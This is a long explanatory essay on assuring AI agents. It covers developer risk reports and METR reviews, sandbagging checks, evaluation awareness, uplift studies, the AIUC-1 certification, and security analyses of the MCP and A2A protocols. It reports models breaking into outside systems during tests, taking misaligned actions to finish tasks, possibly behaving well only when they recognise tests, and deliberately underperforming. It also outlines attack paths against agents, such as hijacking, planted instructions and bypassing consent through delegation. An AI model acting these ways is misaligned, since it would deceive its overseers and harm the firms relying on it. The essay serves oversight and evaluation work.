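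Whether the harm requires stealth depends on which harms the developer has considered. Anthropic claims that its eight scenarios are sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees, citing the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where much of the damage was incidental, including accidental corruption of the company's training process. He also argues that ruling out eight dangers a company has prepared for is little evidence about the ones it hasn't imagined. This objection seems right. A firm could show that its refund agent cannot plan a fraud and still lose money when the agent retries a payment that has already gone through.

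Showing that a model lacks an ability has become difficult because models pass so many of the tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities, but couldn't establish one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

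METR had some reasons for this judgment. Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Its results also fitted the trend from earlier models, and Anthropic shared a little supporting evidence. The judgment may well be correct, but METR had to infer it because the tests didn't reach the limit of the model's abilities.

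Anthropic had run into the same problem in February, when it claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk from automating research. The models had already mastered most of the autonomy tests, so the claim about capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the survey, and the staff work for the company that wants to sell the model, though working with it every day may have taught them more about its weaknesses than any benchmark could show.

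The premise that the tests revealed everything the model can do holds only if elicitation was good and the model tried. To look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked whether any scores had fallen sharply between earlier and later versions of the model during training. Some had, but Anthropic found nothing worrying in those cases. It acknowledges in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model, that this kind of check could easily miss subtle sandbagging. Comparing related tests provides some further protection, since a model's results are suspicious if it fails questions about dangerous biology but correctly answers harmless questions that cover the underlying knowledge.

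### How long the conclusion lasts

Even a sound argument of this kind applies only to the models tested. Suppose a dangerous ability requires finishing tasks m times as long as today's models can finish, and that the length they can finish doubles every D months. The margin then lasts D × log2 m months. With the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reports, a twofold margin lasts 3.6 months and a fourfold margin lasts 7.2. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic publishes its risk assessments every three to six months, so a twofold margin could run out between assessments. At that rate, the length of task models can finish would have grown by about 85% in the 97 days between the report's cut-off date and METR's review.

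Progress can also be sudden. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview, released in April, as a bigger leap than Model 2 was, and lists sudden changes in abilities and tendencies among the limitations of its case for low risk.

One such margin may already be gone. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's report sets the point of concern at twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up. It concluded that its models hadn't reached that point, though it was less confident about this.

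Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even over months. Cotra also thinks that much of the talk of outside "verification" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that someone could verify or disprove. Anthropic's numbered claims partly meet this need, but a claim that harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated is hard to disprove because Anthropic gives no figure that a test could contradict.

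### Arguing from what a model tends to do

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to show either that safeguards would stop it or that it wouldn't try. Safeguards can be off for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an eleven-month gap in filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

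Showing that a model wouldn't try to cause harm is harder than showing that it can't, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave well everywhere or only where somebody is likely to be checking. Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos Preview tried to rule out the second possibility by appealing to capability. Anthropic didn't believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. An argument about what a model would try will stop holding as models improve if it relies on their being bad at deception, just like an argument that relies on weak research skills.

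Known incidents don't settle whether the risk is low either. Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but didn't think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. When Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, the company told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfiguration and that the incidents weren't evidence of misaligned goals. A misconfiguration that let the models reach those systems doesn't explain why they attacked them. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

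A developer can strengthen an argument from propensity with records of real use, details of how it trained the model, and evidence that its tests would catch a misbehaving model. To get that last kind of evidence, it can deliberately train some models to misbehave and measure the share that testers find, though these models may be easier to catch than one that acquired the tendency by accident.

### When a model recognises a test

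Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. The simplest measure is the share of transcripts in which the model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in one. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can also ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, which measures whether it can tell the difference but not whether it does so unprompted. A third method is to look inside the model for activity associated with tests, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse.

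Developers now report evaluation awareness themselves. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs of it in the model than in its predecessor. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. Evaluation awareness was also METR's main point of disagreement in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) warned that awareness might weaken the tests of the model's alignment.

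A clean test result can be much weaker evidence of safety if models recognise the tests. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its owner's work if it had the opportunity. If the tests would catch nine in ten such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1%. If most such models recognise the tests and behave, so that the tests catch only two in ten, a clean result cuts it only to about 8%. Running more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the model would recognise those too.

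This calculation should use the rate at which dangerous models recognise tests. That rate may be higher than average because these models have something to gain from doing so. Mowshowitz argues this in response to Anthropic's view that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment tests.

A model can also pass without recognising that it is being tested, if its training has pushed it towards the answers that the tests reward. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies have taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. Claude raises a similar concern in a review included in Anthropic's report.

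Tests of ability are less affected when a model knows it is being tested, because knowing this doesn't help it solve the task. A success is therefore good evidence of ability. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, since the model could be sandbagging, and the argument from limited capability depends on failures. But a sandbagging model would have to fail convincingly on many related tasks, while testers retrain it and thousands of users look for things it can do. Mowshowitz expects testers to catch deliberate sandbagging over time, but is less hopeful about a model that puts less effort into work it isn't motivated to do. Low effort would matter most in safety research, where nobody knows beforehand how good the result should be.

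### Measuring how much AI helps people do harm

When the worry is that people will misuse a model, testers can measure the danger more directly. They give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. The difference is called uplift. NIST released its draft on uplift studies, SP 2400-801, on 24 November 2026.

A capability test score doesn't directly measure the harm a model could cause. A model may answer hard chemistry questions but be of little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the steps. Another may score modestly but be very good at finding a beginner's mistakes. An uplift study includes these effects because real people do the work.

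Such studies need many participants. Suppose 100 volunteers try to build a harmless imitation of a phishing site with an agent's help and 18 succeed, while 10 of another 100 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is eight percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18, so the agent might not help or might nearly triple the success rate. The testers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of eight points. A finding of "no significant uplift" in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't help.

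The results also go out of date, perhaps faster than those of automatic tests, because recruiting and supervising hundreds of people takes time. Volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than real criminals, and ethical testers can only use safe substitutes for the most dangerous steps. As agents take over more of the work, the person's skill matters less, so a study of beginners with last year's chatbot is weak evidence of what they could do with this year's agent.

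Uplift studies could test what Anthropic says about chemical and biological weapons, but they don't fit its claim about misalignment, which concerns harm the model does without being asked. Even for misuse, testers must decide whether to leave the model's filters on. Testing with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer could gain from the model, while testing with them off measures what someone could gain after stealing the model or getting past the filters.

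## AIUC-1: certifying an agent for business use

AIUC-1 is a private standard under which a vendor can have a particular agent product audited, tested and certified. It was written for buyers such as a firm shopping for a refund agent, which can ask the vendor for a certificate but can't commission anything like METR's review of Anthropic. The standard goes further than most because an agent has to pass outside tests and keep passing them. Its main weakness is that the company that wrote it also runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

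### Who wrote it and what it covers

That company is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup whose founders include people from Anthropic. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry nonprofit that helped develop the standard, lists Stanford, MIT, Google Cloud and Cisco among the other contributors. A consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders advises on it. Some contributors are also customers. Intercom, for example, describes itself as a founding technical contributor and sells a certified agent, Fin. Agent builders know how agents fail, so their help is useful, but they also have an interest in rules their own products can meet.

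Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls, meaning safeguards or procedures that an auditor can check. They fall into six areas. For a refund agent, each could involve questions like these:

- data and privacy: whether the agent keeps customers' bank details confidential;
- security: whether it resists intruders and planted instructions;
- safety: whether it avoids harmful replies, for instance to a customer in distress;
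- reliability: whether it invents a refund policy or misuses its payment tool;
- accountability: whether somebody is responsible for the agent and has a plan for failures;
- society: whether a criminal could turn it against people outside the firm.

Reliability here includes hallucination, the confident invention of facts, so the word covers different ground from Princeton's metrics of consistency and predictability.

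### One agent's route to a certificate

In August 2026 AIUC certified aIQ Capture, an agent system that the accounting firm KPMG built to collect knowledge from within an organisation. An applicant first defines what the certificate will cover. Sensiba, an accounting firm that assesses applicants, starts by identifying the product and the people responsible for it, then reviews the system's architecture. AIUC-1 does not define "agent", as Zeltser points out, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows to include. The scope can include several products. UiPath, an automation company, had three tested together.

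The applicant then gives an auditor evidence about its operational, legal and technical controls. BSI, the British standards company, audits the applicant's governance, policies and processes. AIUC-1 therefore covers the organisation as well as the agent.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. KPMG (2026) reports that aIQ Capture went through more than 900 tests, covering hallucinations, high-risk subjects, unsafe content, hijacking and other attempts to make it fail. The auditor writes a report, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews the controls every year.

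KPMG and AIUC's joint announcement lists Fin, the legal assistant Harvey, and the programming tools Cursor and Lovable as other certified products. In May, Fieldguide (2026) announced a certificate for its agents for auditors. BlackLine's finance platform is probably the closest to the refund agent. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the platform's certification in November.

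Some AIUC-1 auditors also help the companies they assess. Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, offers "certification guidance" as well as collecting evidence and writing reports. Sensiba helps applicants identify gaps. Pointing out gaps is a normal part of an audit, but an auditor that also advises on how to close them is then judging its own advice.

### What the tests can support

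KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not the pass marks or how many tests the agent failed. UiPath reports more than 2,000 test scenarios for its products, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* mentions more than 5,000 simulations for agents that talk to customers. A buyer can't rank the three vendors by these totals. An agent that fails 100 of 5,000 tests may be safer or more dangerous than one that fails ten of 900, depending on the tests and on how serious each failure would be.

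An agent that passes every test may still be vulnerable. Suppose 900 tests are divided evenly among five kinds of failure, including hijacking, and the agent passes them all, so it has resisted 180 hijacking attempts. If those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the attackers' success rate would be 3/180, or about 1.7% per attempt. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 50 doctored invoices would probably succeed at least once.

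Sources disagree on whether applicants can meet AIUC-1's safety requirements with documents alone. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* lists safety among the areas in which applicants must also pass adversarial tests. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, because those controls depend on judgment. Mindgard sells such testing, so it has an interest in the stricter reading. Both could be right if some safety controls require tests and others don't. A buyer can ask a product's vendor which controls AIUC tested.

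The tests KPMG lists also mostly check for things an agent should avoid, so they don't measure how often it finishes its work correctly.

### How it compares with other standards

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares AIUC-1 with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, which focuses on cybersecurity. The table is based mainly on that comparison.

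| Standard | First released | What it examines | Outside certificate | Measured results | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | The organisation | Yes | Testing required, but no scores to reach | Probably about every five years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | The organisation, which applies the guidance itself | No | Testing recommended, but no scores to reach | Every few years |
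| STAR for AI | 2025 | A provider's controls over its AI and cloud services | Yes | Testing required, but no scores to reach | No known schedule |
| AIUC-1 | 2025 | A particular agent product and the vendor's controls | Yes | Minimum scores in standard tests | Quarterly |

The paper discloses a conflict of interest. A footnote lists three of its authors, including the lead author, as AIUC employees, though the author list gives that affiliation for four. Trout and colleagues tried to limit the problem by judging all four standards on the same points and using only the standards' published texts. The other co-authors checked this comparison for accuracy and fairness but take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. Some are from insurers and brokers, who would also gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

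The conflict matters more for the judgments than for the facts. Anyone can check how often each body revises its standard, but it is much harder to check whether AIUC-1 gives outsiders "robust guarantees", and passing a test doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave later.

The standards' treatment of hallucination shows how they differ in practice. AIUC-1 has specific controls for it, such as filters that check whether the source material supports an answer. The agent must also pass outside tests. NIST names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. STAR for AI has only a general control on checking outputs. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention hallucination, and leaves organisations to define and document their own checks.

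But a management standard can catch problems that a product test misses. For example, a vendor might have an excellent agent but nobody assigned to read its error reports. ISO/IEC 42001 also suits a far wider range of AI systems, and it doesn't need rewriting whenever attackers find a new method. BlackLine obtained the ISO certificate for its management system 14 months before it announced the AIUC-1 certificate for its agents (BlackLine, 2025). Zeltser advises buyers to look for both, which seems right for any agent that can move money.

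ISO/IEC 42001 has stronger outside supervision as well. Accreditation bodies check the firms that certify against it, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for those firms. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. BSI advertises three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, but these may not cover its AIUC-1 work.

A partnership announced in October between AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, could add some supervision. The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how a service company protects its customers' data. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and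 agents. Its independence will depend partly on whether the AICPA supervises the agent tests or only the SOC 2 work.

### Why insurers want a certificate

Many existing business insurance policies cover losses caused by AI without mentioning it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and it worries them because they haven't priced the risk. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an American advisory body, has let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers have also filed their own exclusions, and that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. A firm that was covered for its agent's mistakes last year may therefore not be covered now.

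Specialist insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI, with limits of up to $50 million. A certificate helps them decide whom to insure, because it is usually more reliable than a questionnaire the applicant fills in, and the audit produces documents the insurer would otherwise have to request. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained a policy linked to its AIUC-1 certificate. The policy covers the actions of agents that the company's customers deploy.

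In cyber insurance, an insurer may dispute a claim if the policyholder misstated its certification or let it lapse, and Trout and colleagues expect the same with certificates for agents. A certificate would not settle a lawsuit in the United States, where courts decide negligence on the facts of each case, but the test records and audit papers could help a firm show that it took reasonable care.

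The certificate is only a starting point for setting the price. Trout and colleagues contrast an agent that trades shares with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Both could have the same model, safeguards and certificate, but the likely losses are very different.

Suppose a refund agent makes 100,000 payments a year, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and loses an average of $300 on each mistake. The expected loss is $30,000 a year, so an insurer that charges $40,000 has $10,000 left for costs and profit. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the expected loss is $60,000 and the insurer loses money. The insurer therefore has good reason to measure the error rate carefully, and a benchmark score unrelated to payments won't help much.

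The calculation is harder when agents fail together. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year, expects about ten claims a year. If 400 of the insured agents run on the same model and an update breaks them all, the insurer could face 400 claims at once. This risk is realistic because three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through programming interfaces.

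### Two incentives that pull in opposite directions

AIUC's founders argue that selling insurance keeps them honest when they certify agents, because losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly. Insurers have improved safety before. In 1894 American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire risk from electrical equipment. Its mark later became a practical requirement for many products, and building codes came to rely on its listings.

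AIUC also earns money by certifying agents, and strict tests drive applicants away. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings, where rated companies pay the agencies, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses its auditor, so an auditor known for being difficult may lose business. Accountants have seen this pressure in SOC reports. The Journal of Accountancy reports practitioners' warnings that high-volume work, sold as "fast and easy", may reduce quality and objectivity.

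Which incentive is stronger depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. In an invented example, AIUC can earn $50,000 by certifying an agent that ought to fail, and the agent's faults would add $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid all those claims, it would expect to lose $150,000 by issuing the certificate. But if only one certified vendor in five bought insurance through AIUC, and other insurers paid three-quarters of any claim, AIUC's expected cost would be $200,000 × 0.2 × 0.25, or $10,000, and it would expect to gain $40,000. ElevenLabs says its certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer it cover, which suggests that companies other than AIUC carry at least part of the risk.

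The founders' argument is also weaker for losses that the insurance excludes. Trout and colleagues think excluding failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, is the most workable approach for now, because such failures could hit many customers at once. The exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it would remove much of the financial reason to test carefully for hallucination, one of the main things AIUC-1 tests. Some current policies do cover hallucinations, so buyers have to read the wording. Without good logs, it may also be impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from the customer's setup.

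AIUC could make its incentives easier to judge by publishing its pass marks, the share of applicants that fail, and the share of insured losses that it pays out of its own funds. It could also let an outside body accredit the auditors. The founders' argument is plausible, but until then buyers have little evidence to check it against.

### When the model underneath changes

An agent's vendor or the company that supplies its model can replace the model between tests. AIUC-1 has no controls for model suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance and Zeltser both describe a fixed schedule of quarterly tests and annual audits, and neither mentions a retest when the model changes.

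Suppose a vendor updates its agent every 30 days and AIUC tests it every 91. On average, the tested version will be replaced 15 days after the test, so customers will be using the last tested version only about 16% of the time (15/91). With annual tests, the figure would be about 4%. Many updates are harmless, and a good vendor does its own testing, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate which updates were harmless.

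HITRUST, which runs a certification scheme for information security, requires organisations to test an AI system's security before deploying a new model or significantly changing the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. Combining that rule with AIUC-1's quarterly tests would cover both new models and new attacks. This much testing would be expensive for vendors that update often, so a standard could allow a short set of tests for small changes and require the full set for a new model.

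AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. This helps it keep up with attackers, but two certificates issued a year apart may reflect different requirements. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer could also use the contract to require notice before the vendor changes the model.

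### When to build a benchmark, and what to record for each deployment

AIUC certifies agents for many kinds of work, whether or not agents in general are good at that work yet. MLCommons, a consortium that runs industry benchmarks for AI, proposes a more selective approach to agent reliability. It would build an industry benchmark only where research benchmarks show that products are nearing readiness. This saves effort, because if every product failed an expensive official test, buyers would mostly learn what they could have learned from the research. A firm could also treat the absence of a benchmark for some task as a reason for caution.

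It is hard to decide how reliable an agent needs to be. On Princeton's airline tasks, the best agents complete about four in five. That may be enough for a product that drafts replies for staff to approve, but it is far too low for one that pays refunds without approval. Businesses already use agents for work in which reliability is poor, so a certificate based on tests for specific dangers has some value even if nobody can yet set a sensible pass mark for the work as a whole.

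The World Economic Forum's proposal would give each deployment a profile recording the agent's capabilities and what it has authority to do. Suppose two firms buy the same certified refund agent. One limits the agent to 300 refunds a day of at most $100 each, so the firm can lose at most $30,000 a day from refunds. The other sets no limits and could lose everything in the account. Both agents have the same certificate, but their profiles would show the difference in authority.

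Such a profile would give an insurer much of what it needs to set a price, and would help the firm's staff notice when an agent has more access than its job requires. It would need updating whenever someone added a tool or raised a limit. Because the profile is only a description, somebody would still have to check that the payment software refuses the 301st refund.

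## MCP and A2A: what technical protocols do and do not say about an agent

A firm can read a vendor's certificate before it buys an agent, but the agent may later deal with tools and other companies' agents that nobody at the firm has reviewed. Most of what the agent learns about them comes from the messages they exchange. Two widely used protocols define the form of those messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers how an agent calls tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers how one agent hands a task to another.

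Both protocols are young and change quickly. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and its fifth version came out on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. Google released A2A in April 2025. Its first stable version came out on 12 March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), and version 1.0.1 followed in May. In August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A.

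### One refund and two companies' agents

The refund agent finds a customer who seems to have paid invoice 118 twice, once by bank transfer and once by card. A payment company handles the firm's card payments and has its own agent for questions about them. With the current versions of both protocols, the exchange could go like this:

1. The refund agent fetches the payment company's Agent Card, a file at a fixed place on that company's website. The card gives the other agent's name and description, the addresses and message formats it accepts, the way to log in, and a list of skills, one of which is "trace card payments".
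2. The refund agent logs in and asks whether the card payment for invoice 118 cleared. The other agent replies with a task, which has an ID and a state. The state goes from "submitted" to "working", or to "input required" if the agent needs the payment date.
3. The payment company's agent now uses MCP. Its software has fetched a list of tools from the company's payments server, each with a name, a description and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. The model picks the search tool, and the software sends the server a call with the tool's name and the invoice number. The server returns a payment of $80 and a marker showing that the call produced no error.
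4. The agent sends back an artifact, which is A2A's term for the product of a task. It states that a card payment of $80 cleared on 3 March. The agent marks the task "completed".
5. The refund agent uses MCP to call the refund tool on its own firm's server, with the customer's number and the amount.

The refund agent cannot see the third step. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so a client receives the task's ID, states and result, but cannot see the model, tools or reasoning used to produce it. This lets rival companies' agents work together without revealing how they are built. But "completed" is only the other agent's own report, and an agent that had searched the wrong customer's payments could send back messages of the same form.

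### Conformance, identity and capability

The protocols give someone who receives these messages good evidence that the messages follow the protocol's rules (conformance) and some evidence that they come from the agent or company they name (identity). The protocols give almost no evidence that the agent can do the job safely (capability, in a broad sense that includes reliability and propensity).

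Software can check conformance to a protocol. Under a policy that the Model Context Protocol (2026) team announced in May, a new feature can't become a final part of the standard until the protocol's conformance suite includes a test for it. A2A's software kits report an error if an agent sends certain messages in the wrong order. Such checks can prevent some harm. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on tool calls, requires servers to validate all inputs. If the refund tool's schema sets a maximum of $100, a conforming server will reject a refund of $5,000 but accept a refund of $80 to the wrong customer, because that call is valid.

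Following the protocol can also contribute to a mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the July version no longer lets a client resume a broken response over a web connection. If the connection fails before the reply arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. The server cannot recognise the repeat from the new ID, so a fully conforming client could refund the customer twice unless the refund tool has its own idempotency key.

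A2A 1.0 introduced signed Agent Cards to help verify identity. According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, a signature ties the card's contents to a key the client already trusts. The client can then detect a forged or altered card, even if it came from a registry or a stored copy. However, signing is optional, and a dishonest company can also sign its card.

The vendor itself declares the skills on an agent's card. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields, which for each skill are an ID, a name, a description and tags. Optional fields include the provider, login methods, signatures and an icon. None of these fields is for test results. A required field called "capabilities" describes only protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its replies. Ghumare notes that other agents read the skills when deciding where to send work,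 so the examples in them are "closer to product copy than to documentation". A signature on a false list of skills shows who made the false claim, which would help the firm in a later dispute but not when choosing an agent.

Tools have the same weakness. An MCP server can attach notes about a tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data. The Model Context Protocol team (2026) describes a compromise in which all these notes count as hints, and clients must distrust them by default. Even the source of a tool can be unclear, because tool names have to be unique only within one server, so two servers could each offer a tool called "refund". *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) treats the lack of a mandatory check on a tool's provider as a security risk, and measures how often agents ran the wrong provider's tool under several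 rules for choosing between servers.

### AgentRFC's conformance checks

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) examines whether the protocols' rules are strong enough by comparing five protocols, including MCP and A2A, with its own 11 security principles. These include that every operation leaves an audit record, that sensitive actions need explicit consent, and that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has.

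The study extracted the rules from each protocol's documents (37 for MCP) and noted whether each was mandatory, recommended or missing. It then turned the rules into a formal model, which a program searched for any sequence of events that would break a principle. The program found 33 violations in the 55 combinations of protocol and principle.

The count of 33 mixes several kinds of finding, and not all of them are bugs. MCP requires servers to sanitise what their tools return, and Zheng and Zhang found that the official software kit did no sanitising, which they class as a breach of the protocol. The kit's developers could fairly answer that the rule applies to whoever builds a server, and that nobody has a dependable way to remove planted instructions from ordinary text. MCP only recommends logging, so a client that keeps no logs breaks no mandatory rule. A2A had no rules on consent, audit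 or the limits of delegated authority, so the violations there reflect what the researchers think a protocol should contain.

They also modelled five ways of connecting protocols or servers to one another, and 20 of 21 security properties failed. In one pattern, a request avoids a consent rule by passing through a protocol that has none, a flaw that studying either protocol alone wouldn't reveal. For example, the refund firm's software might ask a person to confirm every payment the agent makes through MCP, but if the agent hands a payment to another agent through A2A, the payment could go through without anyone's approval.

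The total of 20 is less striking because the researchers chose the properties, and because no protocol they studied sets security rules for the software that links it to another. A violation is a real gap in the rules as modelled, but the models had only two or three agents, so finding no violation wouldn't show that a larger system was safe. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on official software, but they are withholding the details until the developers have had time to respond.

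### The formal analysis of A2A

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for A2A 1.0. It counts a weakness only if it defeats a security goal stated in the A2A specification and remains when every party obeys every rule and uses every optional safeguard, including signed cards.

Their method uses language models, with people checking the work between stages. The models broke the specification into 929 statements. The team used these to build a map of an A2A exchange, from discovering an agent to ending a task, with 37 states and 76 possible moves between them. The models then searched the map for weaknesses. A further step tried to refute each weakness by checking whether every move was allowed and whether any rule elsewhere in the specification prevented it.

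Eleven weaknesses survived. Three of them matter especially for assurance:

- The protocol has no way to verify an agent's skills. An agent could obey every rule while claiming skills it lacks, receive confidential work on that basis, and return invented results without causing an error.
- Each agent proves its identity only to the next one. In a chain of three, the last agent can't confirm who made the original request.
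- The identifier that groups related messages into a conversation has no owner, so the rules don't keep one client out of another client's conversation.

Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, ran into a version of the second problem in ordinary use. They report in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking a question or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. They say they would choose A2A again.

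The method's precision against expert review was 73.3%, which is consistent with 11 genuine weaknesses among 15 candidates. On 14 other protocols with a known structure, it recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 moves, so its map of A2A may lack some paths, and there could be more than 11 weaknesses. The map still helped. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the specification and asked for attacks, it proposed nine in two attempts, and all nine broke some rule of the protocol. Lotfi and colleagues have reported their two most serious findings to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

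### What the protocols can't express

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, June 2026) examines whether MCP, A2A and three other protocols could support groups of agents that make decisions together. It checks each specification for six features: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a person, and a tamper-evident record from which someone could reconstruct a decision. Each feature earns two points if fully supported and one if partially supported. MCP and A2A each scored one point out of 12, and none of the five protocols scored more than two.

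Escalation and audit matter to a firm with a single refund agent, but voting and dissent hardly do. An MCP server can ask the user for information, and an A2A agent can pause a task to request input. Neither protocol can express a rule such as "a person decides every refund over $500". Each company has to build that rule into its own software, and an outside agent has no standard way to discover it.

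MCP earned its one point for partial audit support, partly because its sessions kept a record of the connection. Kang and Diponegoro used the November 2025 version, and the July 2026 version removed sessions, so MCP may no longer deserve the point. Some of Zheng and Zhang's findings are outdated for the same reason, since one of their principles requires an agent's credentials to end with its session. An assurance standard that relies on a protocol analysis should therefore name the protocol version that the analysis covered.

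A2A could gain many of the missing features without a new core version, because its extension mechanism lets developers add new data, requirements and task states. By June nobody had used an extension for any of the six features. One official extension labels related messages so that engineers can trace them, but it doesn't protect the record from tampering.

### Work on agent identity

"Identity" can refer to several things, and a credential for one doesn't cover the rest. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four, which for the refund agent would be:

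- the trained model;
- the agent as the firm configured it, with its instructions and tools;
- the particular process that is running now;
- the authority the firm has granted, such as permission to pay refunds of up to $100.

A credential might prove that the process is running on the firm's own server even though somebody has changed the agent's instructions. Even a credential that covered all four would establish what the agent is but couldn't be used to predict what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Otsuka and colleagues rate MCP and A2A as partial solutions. MCP leaves identity largely outside its scope, and A2A's signatures protect the agent card but don't fully cover how long access lasts, what it permits and who consented to it.

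Ordinary practice is further behind. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% use shared access keys for them. If three agents share a key, the bank can tell from its log that one of them paid a refund but not which one, and the firm can't cut off the faulty agent without stopping the other two.

CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to deal with some of this. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues consider the paper sound in principle but say it lacks guidance that a company could implement. In October NIST added a set of tenets for agent identity.

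This work could make conformance and identity much easier to establish. A firm could trace a bad refund to the agent that paid it and withdraw that agent's access within minutes, but it still wouldn't know beforehand whether the agent pays refunds correctly. A testbed, such as the one China has for agents, can provide evidence that a document can't, because agents run in it. But a successful run is evidence of capability only if the tasks resemble the agent's real work and the operators count wrong results as well as failed connections.

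### A test result that travels with the agent

The protocols could support the third claim by carrying evidence that someone else produced. A tester would sign a short statement of results, the vendor would attach it to the Agent Card, and a client's software would check it before sending work. The table shows what such a statement would need to include, with invented details for the refund agent.

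| Part of the statement | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | Refund agent 3.2, with the exact model version | Ties the result to what the tester ran |
| Scaffold, instructions and tools | A digest of each | Reveals later changes |
| Tester | Name and public key | Shows whose judgment the client is relying on |
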